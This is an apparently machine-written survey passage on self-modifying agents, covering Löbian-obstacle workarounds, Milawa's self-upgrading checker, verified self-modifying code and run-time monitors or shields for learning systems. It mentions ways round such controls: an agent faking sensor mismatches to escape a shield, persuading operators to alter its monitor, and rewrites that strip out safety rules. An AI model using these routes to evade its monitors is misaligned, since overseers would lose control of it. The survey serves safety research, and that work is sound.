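All these lines depend on contrived axioms such as the one about ψ(n). Pakhomov and Walsh note in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) that the theories mathematicians normally use are well-ordered by consistency strength, so they cannot form an infinite descending line. This matters little for an agent, because the theories only have to be sound and easy to compute.

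### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* keeps one theory throughout but changes what permits an agent to act. The theory has a new predicate, "is assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. It includes the axiom scheme "if φ, then φ is assertible", but lacks the converse, "if φ is assertible, then φ", and the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility. With either of these, a sentence that denies its own assertibility would cause problems.

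The theory proves that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if proving φ permits an action, proving "φ is assertible" permits it too. Suppose an agent may start a motor once it proves that the motor is safe at every step n. It has proved "for every n, my theory proves that the motor is safe at step n", but it cannot infer from this that the motor is safe at every step. It can infer that each instance is assertible, and another axiom then gives "it is assertible that the motor is safe at every step". By Weaver's rule, the agent may start the motor.

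The designer has good grounds to accept this rule, because Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. An agent reasoning inside the theory has less assurance, because all the axioms would still hold if every sentence were assertible, including 0 = 1. Only the designer, not the agent, can infer that a sentence is true from its being assertible.

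For successors that act on their own, Weaver uses layers of assertibility. One layer is "the goal is assertible", two layers are "it is assertible that the goal is assertible", and so on. The theory has constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., with axioms stating that each is one greater than the next. Agent i acts only after proving that its action makes the goal assertible through κᵢ layers. If agent 2 has such a proof for κ₂ layers, agent 1 can add one more layer to get κ₁, so agent 1 may activate agent 2. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all these axioms, because they would have to decrease forever.

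This version permits far too much, because it proves Z(i) for every i, where Z(i) means "0 = 1 is assertible through κᵢ layers". Let S be the statement "this theory proves every Z(i)", and suppose the theory proves S. Then for each i, it proves that Z(i+1) is provable. Since whatever it proves is assertible, it also proves that Z(i+1) is assertible, which adds a layer and gives Z(i). So if S is provable, it is true, and arithmetic can verify this implication. By Löb's theorem S is provable, and the same steps then give a proof of every Z(i).

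Every statement follows from 0 = 1, so the theory proves that any goal is assertible through κ₁ layers. Agent 1 may therefore take any action, including turning the motor after a stop signal. Apart from Löb's theorem, the argument uses only steps that Weaver uses to approve agent 2.

Weaver thought the delegation problem, as then posed, was unlikely to have a standard solution. Fallenstein's sequence is a standard solution for Π1 goals. It came from a workshop that Weaver thanks for discussions.

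### Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge and belief

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two logics that drop the iteration premise used to prove Löb's theorem, for both knowledge and belief, so the theorem no longer follows. For knowledge, this premise is positive introspection, meaning that an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ. The logics still assume that whatever an agent knows is true and that it never believes a contradiction.

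In place of introspection, the first logic requires that an agent that believes φ not also believe that it doesn't know φ. The second requires only that such an agent not know that it doesn't know φ. In either logic, an agent can know that its successor is safe without knowing that it knows this. Ahrenbach considers this realistic for agents with limited information.

The change cannot help an agent whose knowledge consists of what it has proved in arithmetic, because arithmetic satisfies iteration whatever the designer chooses. It also doesn't make the logics safe for self-referring sentences, which Ahrenbach wants the agents to handle. Let K be the sentence "the agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, K would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know K, which makes K true. The logic has now proved K, and it has a rule that agents know whatever it proves,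 so the agent knows K, which is a contradiction. No step used introspection. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this argument, the knower paradox, in 1960. To avoid it, the agent would also have to give up something else, such as the rule that it knows every theorem.

### Artemov's selector proofs

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) questions whether Gödel's second theorem prevents a theory from proving itself consistent. He treats consistency as an infinite series of statements: "derivation 0 does not end in 0 = 1", "derivation 1 does not end in 0 = 1" and so on. A selector proof of such a series consists of a program that writes a proof of each statement and a single proof that the program always succeeds.

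For Peano arithmetic, the program uses partial definitions of truth. For each level of complexity, there is a formula of arithmetic that defines truth for sentences up to that level, though no formula defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic. Given a derivation d, the program finds a level that covers every line of d. It then writes a proof that the axioms in d are true under that level's definition and that each rule of inference preserves this truth. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true under the definition, so d does not end in it. Peano arithmetic proves that the program succeeds for every d.

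Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense that David Hilbert intended. On this view, Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of only one formula, which is stronger than consistency because it also covers the "nonstandard" numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot exclude. Artemov claims that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI.

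Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the construction to ZF and many other theories, but concludes that a selector proof gives neither the usual consistency sentence nor a general step from "provable" to "true". Grobner also describes a much simpler program. If d is not a proof of 0 = 1, the program writes out the calculation showing this. If d is such a proof, the program uses the contradiction to prove that d is not one. The theory can prove that this program always succeeds, even if the theory is inconsistent. Artemov excludes such programs by requiring an informal proof of consistency behind the formal one, and replies that Gödel's theorem also needs an informal judgement about which formula expresses consistency.

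An agent does not need to settle that dispute, because its difficulty is the step that Grobner identifies. To approve a successor in advance, the parent needs the general statement "if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)". A selector proof gives the parent only "for every d, T proves that d does not end in 0 = 1", and the parent cannot remove "T proves that". Weaver had used the same fact about consistency to illustrate the difficulty in 2013. If the successor hands over a particular derivation, the selector applies to it, but the parent could check that derivation directly.

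Artemov reports two further limits. Peano arithmetic has no selector proof of its own consistency in which all the proofs that the program writes use only a fixed finite set of axioms, because Peano arithmetic could combine them into a proof of a single general statement of its consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Peano arithmetic also has no selector proof of the consistency of any theory that contains both Peano arithmetic and the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent". A parent that reasons in Peano arithmetic therefore cannot use a selector proof to show that a successor's theory is consistent if it is one of these stronger theories.

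### The repairs compared

The table uses Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirements for a solution: an unlimited line of similar successors, no steady loss of strength, no need to predict the successor's actions, and an agent that treats itself as part of the world.

| Repair | Requirements met | What the agent must believe or accept | Properties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's infinite descent | All four | The false statement that ZFC is inconsistent | Safety; its proofs of liveness can be wrong |
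| Fallenstein's parameter κ | All four, with one theory throughout | A number κ that it cannot prove to be above 0 | Whatever must hold for the next κ steps |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | All four, though each theory proves slightly less than the last | ψ(n), which each agent checks for its own n | Π1 sentences: safety and some comparisons of discounted reward |
| Sequence of 1-consistent theories | All four in principle; no agent design yet | That the next theory is 1-consistent, which each theory proves | Π2 sentences, including many liveness properties |
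| Weaver's rule for single judgements | Not a line of successors | "Assertible" as permission to act, without the step to "true" | Any sentence of arithmetic |
| Weaver's layers for successors | None, because they permit every action | Constants κ₁, κ₂, … that decrease forever | None |
| Ahrenbach's logics | None shown | That it may know something without knowing that it knows it | Knowledge and belief, if the language excludes the knower sentence |
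| Artemov's selector proofs | None, because "provable" does not yield "true" | Nothing beyond Peano arithmetic | One finished derivation at a time |

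## Proof checkers and machine code that change themselves under proof

An agent that replaces its proof checker needs some assurance about the new one. The Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from proving its own theory sound, but a weaker claim about the new checker is enough for some upgrades. Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for the dissertation *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009). Milawa starts as a small proof checker and replaces its checker ten times with a more powerful one, each time after a formal proof of such a claim.

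### How Milawa replaces its checker

Milawa's kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 lines define the Level 1 checker, which accepts only the most primitive steps of logic. The rest processes commands that let a user submit a theorem with its proof, or define a new function with a proof that it always finishes. The switch command replaces the current checker with a function the user has defined.

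Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain the condition for a switch. The user must first prove a "fidelity claim" about the new checker:

for every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then Level 1 accepts some p as a proof of φ.

The current checker verifies the proof of this claim, but the claim always refers to Level 1, no matter how many switches have taken place.

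One of the new rules at Level 2 goes from "A or B" to "B or A" in a single step. Level 1 gets there as follows:

1. A ∨ B, which the user has already proved.
2. ¬A ∨ A, which Level 1 accepts for any formula A.
3. B ∨ A, by the cut rule, which derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. Here C is A.

To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that adds lines 2 and 3 to any Level 1 proof of A ∨ B, and proved that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof of B ∨ A. Level 2 has 26 new rules, each with such a function, so by induction every formula with a Level 2 proof also has a Level 1 proof.

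The long proof must exist, but nobody has to generate it, as Moore stresses in *Milawa*. This matters at the higher levels, where the checker includes a rewriter that simplifies formulas without recording its steps. Davis proved that this rewriter always gives the same result as a slower one that does record them, and that a function can turn the record into a Level 1 proof.

The fidelity claim describes a mathematical function, but after a switch the kernel runs a Lisp program. The kernel therefore creates both from the same definition and stops users from redefining its functions. Without these precautions, a user could prove the claim about one checker and run a different one.

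### Eleven levels

The proof of the fidelity claim for Level 2 uses only Level 1 steps and takes up 1.7 GB. It includes 4,188 theorems, most of them groundwork about the kernel's basic functions and its logic. Switching directly from Level 1 to Level 11 would have required a proof too large to construct, so Davis added levels in between. The files for the whole sequence contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 GB.

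Davis and Myreen measured the benefit by writing out the proof of one moderately difficult theorem at every level. The table gives some results, with sizes in ordered pairs, the units from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | What the level adds | Size of the proof (million pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | Construction failed with over 25 GB of memory in use | – |
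| 2 | Basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 7 | Full splitting into cases | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional equations | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

The Level 11 checker is in effect a full theorem prover. According to Davis's website, Kookamara, this program also found the proofs that justify the earlier switches and wrote them in a form that Level 1 can check. This is not circular, because if the prover makes a mistake, the checker rejects the resulting proof.

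### Relative correctness and Gödel's second theorem

Let T be Milawa's logic. The fidelity claim implies that if the new checker accepts φ, then T proves φ. It does not imply that φ is true or that T is consistent. If T were inconsistent, every formula would have a proof and the claim would hold trivially. Proving the claim therefore does not require proving that T is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem does not rule out a proof of the claim.

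The same theorem explains why this test cannot approve a stronger logic. Suppose a new checker accepts "T is consistent" as an axiom. Its fidelity claim then implies that T proves this sentence, which a consistent T cannot do, so the claim is false. A sound T does not prove false claims, so the kernel will never install this checker. All eleven levels therefore accept the same theorems, apart from limits on time and memory, whereas successors get weaker under descending trust.

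Although T can justify each particular switch, it cannot prove that the switch command is safe in general. The fidelity claim for a checker that accepts every formula is that T proves every formula, so the kernel would install that checker if T proved its own inconsistency. To rule this out, T would have to prove that it does not prove its own inconsistency. A theory that fails to prove even one sentence is consistent, so T would then also prove its own consistency.

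The designer needs to assume something stronger than the consistency of T, such as its soundness, and has to justify that assumption outside T. Some consistent theories prove themselves inconsistent, and a kernel based on such a theory would install the careless checker.

### From the logic to the processor

Davis and Myreen supplied that outside proof with HOL4, a proof assistant whose logic is stronger than Milawa's. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that the Jitawa system runs this code correctly. Together these results show that the kernel can never accept a false formula, whatever sequence of commands and switches a user enters.

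Jitawa consists of 8,200 verified x86 machine instructions. It compiles each function to machine code when the user defines it, so after a switch the processor runs instructions that did not exist when Milawa started. The full sequence of switches takes five days, about eight times as long as on a fast, unverified Lisp system.

The theorem still depends on a model of the processor and on HOL4. It also assumes that about 400 lines of unverified code set up the memory correctly, and that a few outside functions handle input and output as they should.

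### Reflection in higher-order logic

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, consider an operating system that can replace itself but must never overwrite a certain file. Its designer could require a proof that each update is safe until the next replacement, and check that the update leaves the replacement procedure unchanged. If the update may change that procedure too, the designer needs the soundness schema to cover proofs about everything the update may install later.

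Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software for HOL4 that proves instances of this schema, "if φ is provable, then φ". Higher-order logic (HOL) can make general statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects. They distinguish "inner HOL", the logic of the submitted proofs, from "outer HOL", in which the designer reasons about those proofs. The argument for a given φ has two parts:

- Whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms. Kumar and colleagues had proved this earlier.
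- The software builds a particular model in which the inner version of φ is true exactly when φ is true in outer HOL. It works through the formula piece by piece and produces a proof that the two match.

So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model and therefore in outer HOL.

By Gödel's second theorem, outer HOL must assume something that inner HOL does not. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but ZFC cannot prove it if ZFC is consistent.

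Inner HOL cannot use the extra assumption, so one such cardinal pays for only one round of trust. To cover more rounds, Fallenstein and Kumar use a variable number of cardinals. Let LCA(t) say roughly that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Let Safe(t, v) say that system v and the updates it permits behave safely for t updates. The operating system installs v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL of this statement:

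for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves in outer HOL that whenever such a proof exists, the following is true:

for every t, if LCA(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

The designer can now verify the initial system, v₀. Suppose LCA(t + 1) holds and v₀ installs v. Then v is safe for t updates, and installing v was one update, so v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates. Together with a direct proof that v₀ is safe before any update, this gives "for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v₀)". v₀ places the same condition on its updates, so an update can keep an equally general replacement procedure, which can be justified in the same way.

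The variable t plays a similar role to Fallenstein's parameter κ and has a similar drawback. The system proves only that if enough large cardinals exist, it is safe. To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the designer must accept LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, a still stronger assumption, provides a setting in which this holds.

They also suggest an extensible version of HOL that would install a new checker after a proof that everything the checker accepts is true. If this system can assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, it can install a checker that has "HOL is consistent" as an axiom. A system that followed Milawa's rule and worked in plain HOL could not. But the installing system's theory must still be stronger than the theory of the checker it installs.

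Fallenstein and Kumar built the reasoning software but not the operating system. Kumar's team later tried to prove a theorem about agents that replace themselves several times in Botworld, a simulated environment. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, reports that Kumar considered this a massive undertaking. The team built much of the infrastructure, but there seems to be no report of a finished theorem.

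### Newer verified checkers

Another way to extend a theorem prover safely is to leave its kernel unchanged. Provers in the LCF style, named after an early system, store theorems as a special type of data that only a few functions can create, one for each basic rule of inference. Users can add any program without proving anything about it, because the program can produce a theorem only by calling those functions. The kernel thus limits what added programs can do, as the wrapper does for a motor controller, whereas Milawa's method acts as a gate that checks each new proof checker before it is used.

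HOL Light, an LCF-style prover, has a kernel of about 400 lines. In 2022 members of the CakeML project, which develops a verified compiler, published Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, Sewell, Myreen and colleagues (2023) extended the compiler so that a running program can compile and execute new code. They describe the result as the first verified run-time environment that can support a standard LCF-style prover. CakeML's *Publications* also lists a 2023 paper on fast, verified computation in Candle.

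Carneiro's *Metamath Zero* presents a system designed to be simple, with a formal specification written in its own language. Checking time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. Such a system can in principle prove that its checker's code follows the rules of its logic, but not that those rules are consistent.

### Machine code that rewrites itself

Proofs about ordinary programs often use a Hoare logic, in which {P} C {Q} means that if condition P holds before code C runs, then condition Q holds afterwards. The code is separate from the conditions, so P and Q cannot describe changes to the code. In 1991 R. Gerth proposed treating all code as data and demonstrated the idea on a few small programs for an invented machine.

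Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published a Hoare logic for self-modifying code in 2007. Myreen's 2010 paper *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* describes how they divide a program into blocks of code that may overlap and may or may not be present in memory. A proof must show that whenever execution starts at an address, one of the permitted blocks is there. They used this logic to verify many small programs for two kinds of processor.

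Myreen's own logic makes the treatment of code as data explicit:

{P} C {Q} means the same as {P, and memory holds C} ∅ {Q, and memory holds C}.

The symbol ∅ means that no code is fixed in advance. Once the code is part of the conditions, the code in memory can differ before and after a step. The motor proof used the same idea when it added the program c to the state.

#### A jump that replaces itself

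Myreen applies the logic to just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. One version translates a part of the program only when a jump first leads there. The machine code for that jump initially calls the compiler, which translates the part and then overwrites the call with a direct jump.

Suppose the machine code at address 1000 represents a jump to instruction 6, and the compiler will put the translation of instruction 6 at address 1200. The addresses are only for illustration. The following conditions hold before and after the rewrite:

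| Part of the state | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes at 1000 to 1004 | 83 F1 06 FF D3: "set register ecx to 6 and call the compiler" | E9 C3 00 00 00: "jump to address 1200" |
| Compiler's table entry for instruction 6 | None | 1200 |
| Memory from address 1200 | Free space | Translation of instruction 6 |
| Register ecx | 0 | 0 |
| Register ebx | Address of the compiler | Address of the compiler |

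C3 is hexadecimal for 195, which is the distance from 1005, the first address after the jump, to 1200. Both versions are five bytes long, so the rewrite does not disturb the code that follows.

Myreen's invariant allows the bytes at a jump to be in either their original or their rewritten form, because a statement like "the bytes at 1000 call the compiler" becomes false after the rewrite. For every jump to an instruction p in the translated code, either the bytes call the compiler with the number p, or the table has an address for p and the bytes jump to that address. The memory at every address in the table must also hold a correct translation.

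The rewrite at address 1000 preserves this invariant. The bytes there used to call the compiler with the number 6, and now they jump to 1200, the table's address for instruction 6, where there is a correct translation. Other jumps remain correct as long as the compiler keeps the existing table entries and translations.

A real processor keeps copies of recent instructions in a cache and may run an old copy after the bytes in memory have changed. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg ignored this cache, but Myreen's model includes it. Myreen assumes that only one type of instruction, a jump to an address held in a register, clears the cache. The proof has to show that the processor never runs an outdated copy in place of new code.

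#### What the compiler guarantees

Myreen's compilers translate programs built from eight kinds of instruction, such as "subtract" and "jump if equal". Myreen proved that if such a program reaches its stop instruction, and there is enough memory, the machine code also finishes with the same result. This covers termination as well as safety, whereas the logic of Cai, Shao and Vaynberg shows only that a program gives no wrong result if it finishes. Myreen's theorem applies only to programs that halt, so the compiler does not have to determine which ones do.

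Myreen tested the compiler that translates everything at the start. With it, a program computing the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000 took about 0.13 seconds, as did a compiled C program.

Later work has applied such methods to larger systems. Jitawa, which runs Milawa, contains a verified just-in-time compiler. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* presents a logic that also supports self-modifying code, though the cryptographic library in its case studies may not contain any.

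### How far this is from free redesign

Milawa and Myreen's compilers change under a fixed specification. A new checker must agree with Level 1, and new machine code must do what the original program does. A designer could apply the same kind of test to the motor's stop rule. If a new controller sends only commands that the old one could have sent after the same inputs, it obeys the rule whenever the old one does. The designer can approve such a change without knowing whether the old controller is safe, though any fault in the old one may carry over.

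Such comparisons work well for making a program faster, but they exclude many changes an agent might want. A better planner should sometimes do things the old planner would never have done. To approve it, a designer needs a specification of acceptable outcomes, not just an earlier program to compare it with. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, called proofs about AI premature because the specifications were still unclear.

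The possible changes were also highly structured. Each jump in Myreen's compiler has only two permitted forms, and a fixed scheme translates every instruction, so one proof completed before the compiler runs covers every rewrite. Milawa accepts a much wider range of new checkers, but people planned all ten of its switches. Davis first worked out the proofs in another theorem prover, then studied which steps took up the most space to decide what each level should add.

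Milawa also never replaces the part of the kernel that processes commands and requires the fidelity claim. An agent that redesigns itself freely could change that requirement too, but it would need the kind of reasoning that Fallenstein and Kumar developed for their operating system to approve the change.

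## A learning system held by a monitor it cannot rewrite

Milawa keeps fixed only the code that requires a proof before each switch. A designer can instead rely much more on a fixed part and prove nothing about the part that changes. In this design, a learning program proposes actions, and a monitor that it cannot rewrite blocks any action that would break a rule. The safety proof covers the monitor and its control over the machinery, so the learner can retrain itself or replace its code in any way.

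### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor sees each step that a program is about to take, and halts the program if that step would break the rule. It does not know what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs. It must therefore judge each run separately, by what has happened so far, and reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider concludes that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

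The monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. Any violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can halt the program just before it reaches the limit.

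Shutdown rules suit monitors well because a monitor can carry out the shutdown itself. A monitor that controls the power supply can ensure that the motor has no power three seconds after a stop signal, though it cannot make the controller acknowledge the signal in that time.

### Undecidable in advance, enforceable step by step

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checking a program before it runs and with rewriting it before it runs. A rewriter must always produce a program that obeys the rule, and it must not change the behaviour of a program that already does.

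| Method | Rules it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check in advance | Exactly the decidable ones | The program halts within 100 steps |
| Monitor | Only Π1 rules, and not all of them | The program never writes to the boot sector of a disk |
| Rewriter | Some Π1 rules and some harder ones | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever write to the boot sector. The monitor can still prevent such writes by checking before each step whether that step would write there, and halting the program if so. This check is a short calculation, and it works even for a program that would write there only after finding a contradiction in ZFC.

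Step-by-step enforcement fails if the last chance to prevent harm comes before the monitor can detect it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program, so the rule forbids a program from using the resource after its own announcement. A monitor can detect the forbidden use, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. To act in time, it would have to block the announcement whenever the program would use the resource again, and no algorithm can predict that for every program. Hamlen and colleagues therefore correct earlier work that had treated all Π1 rules as enforceable by monitors.

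A self-modifying agent creates the same problem if it can send a successor to a computer that the monitor does not control. Either the monitor must block the transfer, or someone must judge the successor's code in advance.

Rewriting can enforce the secret-file rule, which no monitor can enforce because the rule compares what a program does in two situations. The rewriter changes the program so that every directory listing the program receives omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and nobody has to determine which programs those are. The wrapper for motor controllers works the same way. But no rewriter can enforce the rule "the program halts on at least one input" without changing which inputs some compliant programs halt on.

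### A learner inside a proved envelope

Physical systems need a logic that covers motion as well as computation. Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, describes a system as a repeated cycle of a control decision followed by motion according to differential equations. A typical safety claim has this form:

init → [(ctrl; plant)\*] safe

It means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies *init*, *safe* holds after any number of cycles. The program *ctrl* can list several permitted actions without choosing between them, so a learner can make the choice.

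Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, applied this to a car that follows another. Let p be the gap between the cars and v the speed at which the gap grows, so v is negative when the cars are getting closer. The following car makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may always brake, which increases v at rate A. It may keep its speed relative to the leader if v is 0. It may speed up, which reduces v at rate B, only if

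p + vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v − BT)²/(2A).

The left side is the gap after T seconds of speeding up. The right side is the distance the car would then need to match the leader's speed by braking.

Fulton and Platzer leave A, B and T as symbols. Suppose A is 5 m/s², B is 2 m/s², T is 1 second, and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. If the car speeds up for one second, the gap shrinks by 11 metres and is then closing at 12 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 144/10 = 14.4 metres. The car may therefore speed up or brake if the gap is at least 25.4 metres, and must brake if it is smaller.

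The invariant is p ≥ v²/(2A), which means the car always has enough room to brake. The spare distance is p − v²/(2A). While the car brakes, the spare distance stays constant, because the gap and the distance needed for braking change by the same amount. While the car speeds up, the spare distance falls if the gap is closing and rises if it is opening. It may rise and then fall, so it is lowest at the start or the end of the interval. The invariant ensures that it is not negative at the start, and the test before speeding up ensures the same at the end. The gap therefore never drops below zero.

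The proof does not depend on how the car chooses among the permitted actions. Fulton and Platzer use the ModelPlex tool to derive two run-time checks from the formula. One tests whether a proposed action is permitted, and the other tests whether the car's last movement matched the equations. As long as the movements match, the learner may choose only permitted actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the equations describe the environment correctly, the system reaches only safe states during and after training. The theorem covers any learning algorithm, so it would also cover a learner that rewrites its own code, provided that the learner cannot alter the two checks.

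#### What the experiment found

Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simple simulation with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states:

| Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checks | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
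| With the checks | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The checks prevented every crash, but the car still lost track of the leader from 96% of the starting states. According to the paper's text, the checks reduced the number of such cases, but its figures show a large increase, because most runs that would have crashed fell behind instead. Apart from preventing crashes, the checks hardly improved the car's driving. Among the runs without a crash, about 4% were steady with the checks and 3% without them.

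In a second test, the simulator sometimes moved the cars two units closer together, which the equations did not allow for. With a 5% chance of such a shift, 100,000 steps of training with the checks produced a policy that crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary Q-learning.

When a movement does not match the equations, this design lets the learner try any action, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. This makes sense for a car that a gust of wind has pushed into an unfamiliar situation. It would be dangerous for an agent that can disturb its own sensors, because the agent could create a mismatch and free itself from the restrictions. Braking after a mismatch would be safer for such an agent.

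#### Later shields

Later work has tried to make the envelope less dependent on one fixed model. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Platzer presents a method for learning with several candidate models, some of which may be wrong. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds adaptive shields from proofs that contain parameters. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Fulton and Platzer used, to neural car control.

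A monitor can still greatly reduce performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a learned statistical model of the system's motion with a backup controller that takes over when necessary. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the shielded learner was always safe but earned an average reward of 31. A method without a shield, which only trains the learner to respect the constraints, earned 152 and was safe 98% of the time. In another simulated task, the shield handed control to the backup controller at every step. The paper concludes that performance depends critically on the backup controller and on the size of the region the designers have verified.

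### An incomplete logic that is complete relative to its equations

Differential dynamic logic is incomplete, although arithmetic on the real numbers alone is decidable. *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) uses differential equations to define the natural numbers as the points where a solution equals zero. For example, a wave that crosses zero once a second marks the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A logic that can define the natural numbers and can add and multiply can express all of arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem applies to it. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) states that the purely discrete and purely continuous parts of differential dynamic logic are each incomplete.

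Platzer's relative completeness theorem shows that the logic's unprovable truths come from differential equations. Every true formula of the logic has a proof if we may assume the true statements about differential equations that the proof needs. No computer can list all those statements, but decisions, loops and their interaction with motion add no further obstacle. A better method for differential equations therefore gives a better method for the whole system.

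*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) adds the more practical result that the logic can prove every true invariant of a differential equation and refute every false one, provided the invariant is written in real arithmetic. In theory, a proof of a true safety claim can fail only if the invariant it needs cannot be written that way. The braking invariant p ≥ v²/(2A) is written in real arithmetic, so incompleteness does not prevent a proof for the car.

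*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) drops the assumption about differential equations for claims that, roughly, a system can reach a certain state even if conditions change slightly. It shows that every true claim of this kind is provable. This is consistent with Gödel's theorem because such a claim, unlike a safety claim, resembles "this program halts", which a finite run can confirm.

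### Rules inside and outside the agent's write access

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that only enforcement from outside a self-modifying program can guarantee a safety rule, whether by hardware, a separate program or an institution that the agent cannot alter. They study programs that simulate their own code for a limited time, evaluate the result and output a successor. Their theorem states that such a program can turn into any other program through a finite series of rewrites. They infer that for any safety rule in the code, some series of rewrites removes it, and that the routine protecting the rule can be removed the same way.

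The theorem is false as stated. By the paper's definition, each program's evaluation and modification routines determine exactly one successor, so a program whose modification routine always returns the same code can never become anything else. The proof replaces these routines with others, including an evaluator that accepts everything, so it doesn't show what a program can become while a strict evaluator stays in place. The motor program with a closed set G is a counterexample to the broader conclusion, since all its code is replaceable but every successor obeys the rule.

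The advice is still good in practice because it makes the rule easier to guarantee. If the rule is stored inside the agent, a designer must prove that the agent's code will never remove it, which is very hard for a large learned system. If the rule is in a separate monitor, the proof can ignore the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues consider human and institutional oversight the only such boundary available at present, and recommend that people be able to veto each self-modification. For rules as simple as the motor rule, a small circuit would also work. An agent can get around human oversight by persuading its operators to change the monitor, which in effect gives it write access.

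#### Release gates with standing invariants

A system that gains new abilities may also gain new ways around its monitor. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) proposes that developers commit to a set of acceptance tests before writing each new feature and rerun all earlier tests at every release. Soni applied this to an agent platform called Antahkarana, whose test suite grew from 122 tests to 563.

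Six invariants apply to every release. The most important is that each action must go through a control component, which issues a single-use token for every action it allows. The parts that act on the world do nothing without a token. Another invariant lets the system tighten its own policy automatically but requires a person to approve any loosening. Schneider's analysis supports this asymmetry, because forbidding more behaviour can never break a safety property. However, a system that keeps tightening its policy may end up doing nothing. The remaining invariants cover audit records, the use of hashes in place of sensitive data, optional features, and writing the tests first.

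The platform's improver writes its policy changes in a language that has no terms for the tests or for the component that judges them, so it cannot express a change to either.

The machine-checked part is small. A checker goes through all 291 reachable states of a simplified model and confirms that no action happens without a valid token, that no action follows a supervisor's order to pause or stop, and that no token works twice. A summary table lists six rules as covered by this check, but the detailed account includes only these three. To show that the checker can detect errors, Soni also ran it on three deliberately broken models, and it found a violation in each. A later check tries all 72 possible inputs to a model of the gate that controls changes to the system's own abilities. This gate should accept only a strict, verified improvement.

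The checks do not cover the full implementation or the learned component that estimates an action's risk. If that component rates a dangerous action as harmless, the control component may issue a valid token, and the action goes ahead without breaking any of the checked rules. Soni acknowledges that the proof is limited in scope and that all the results come from the project's own tests.

### The gap between model and world

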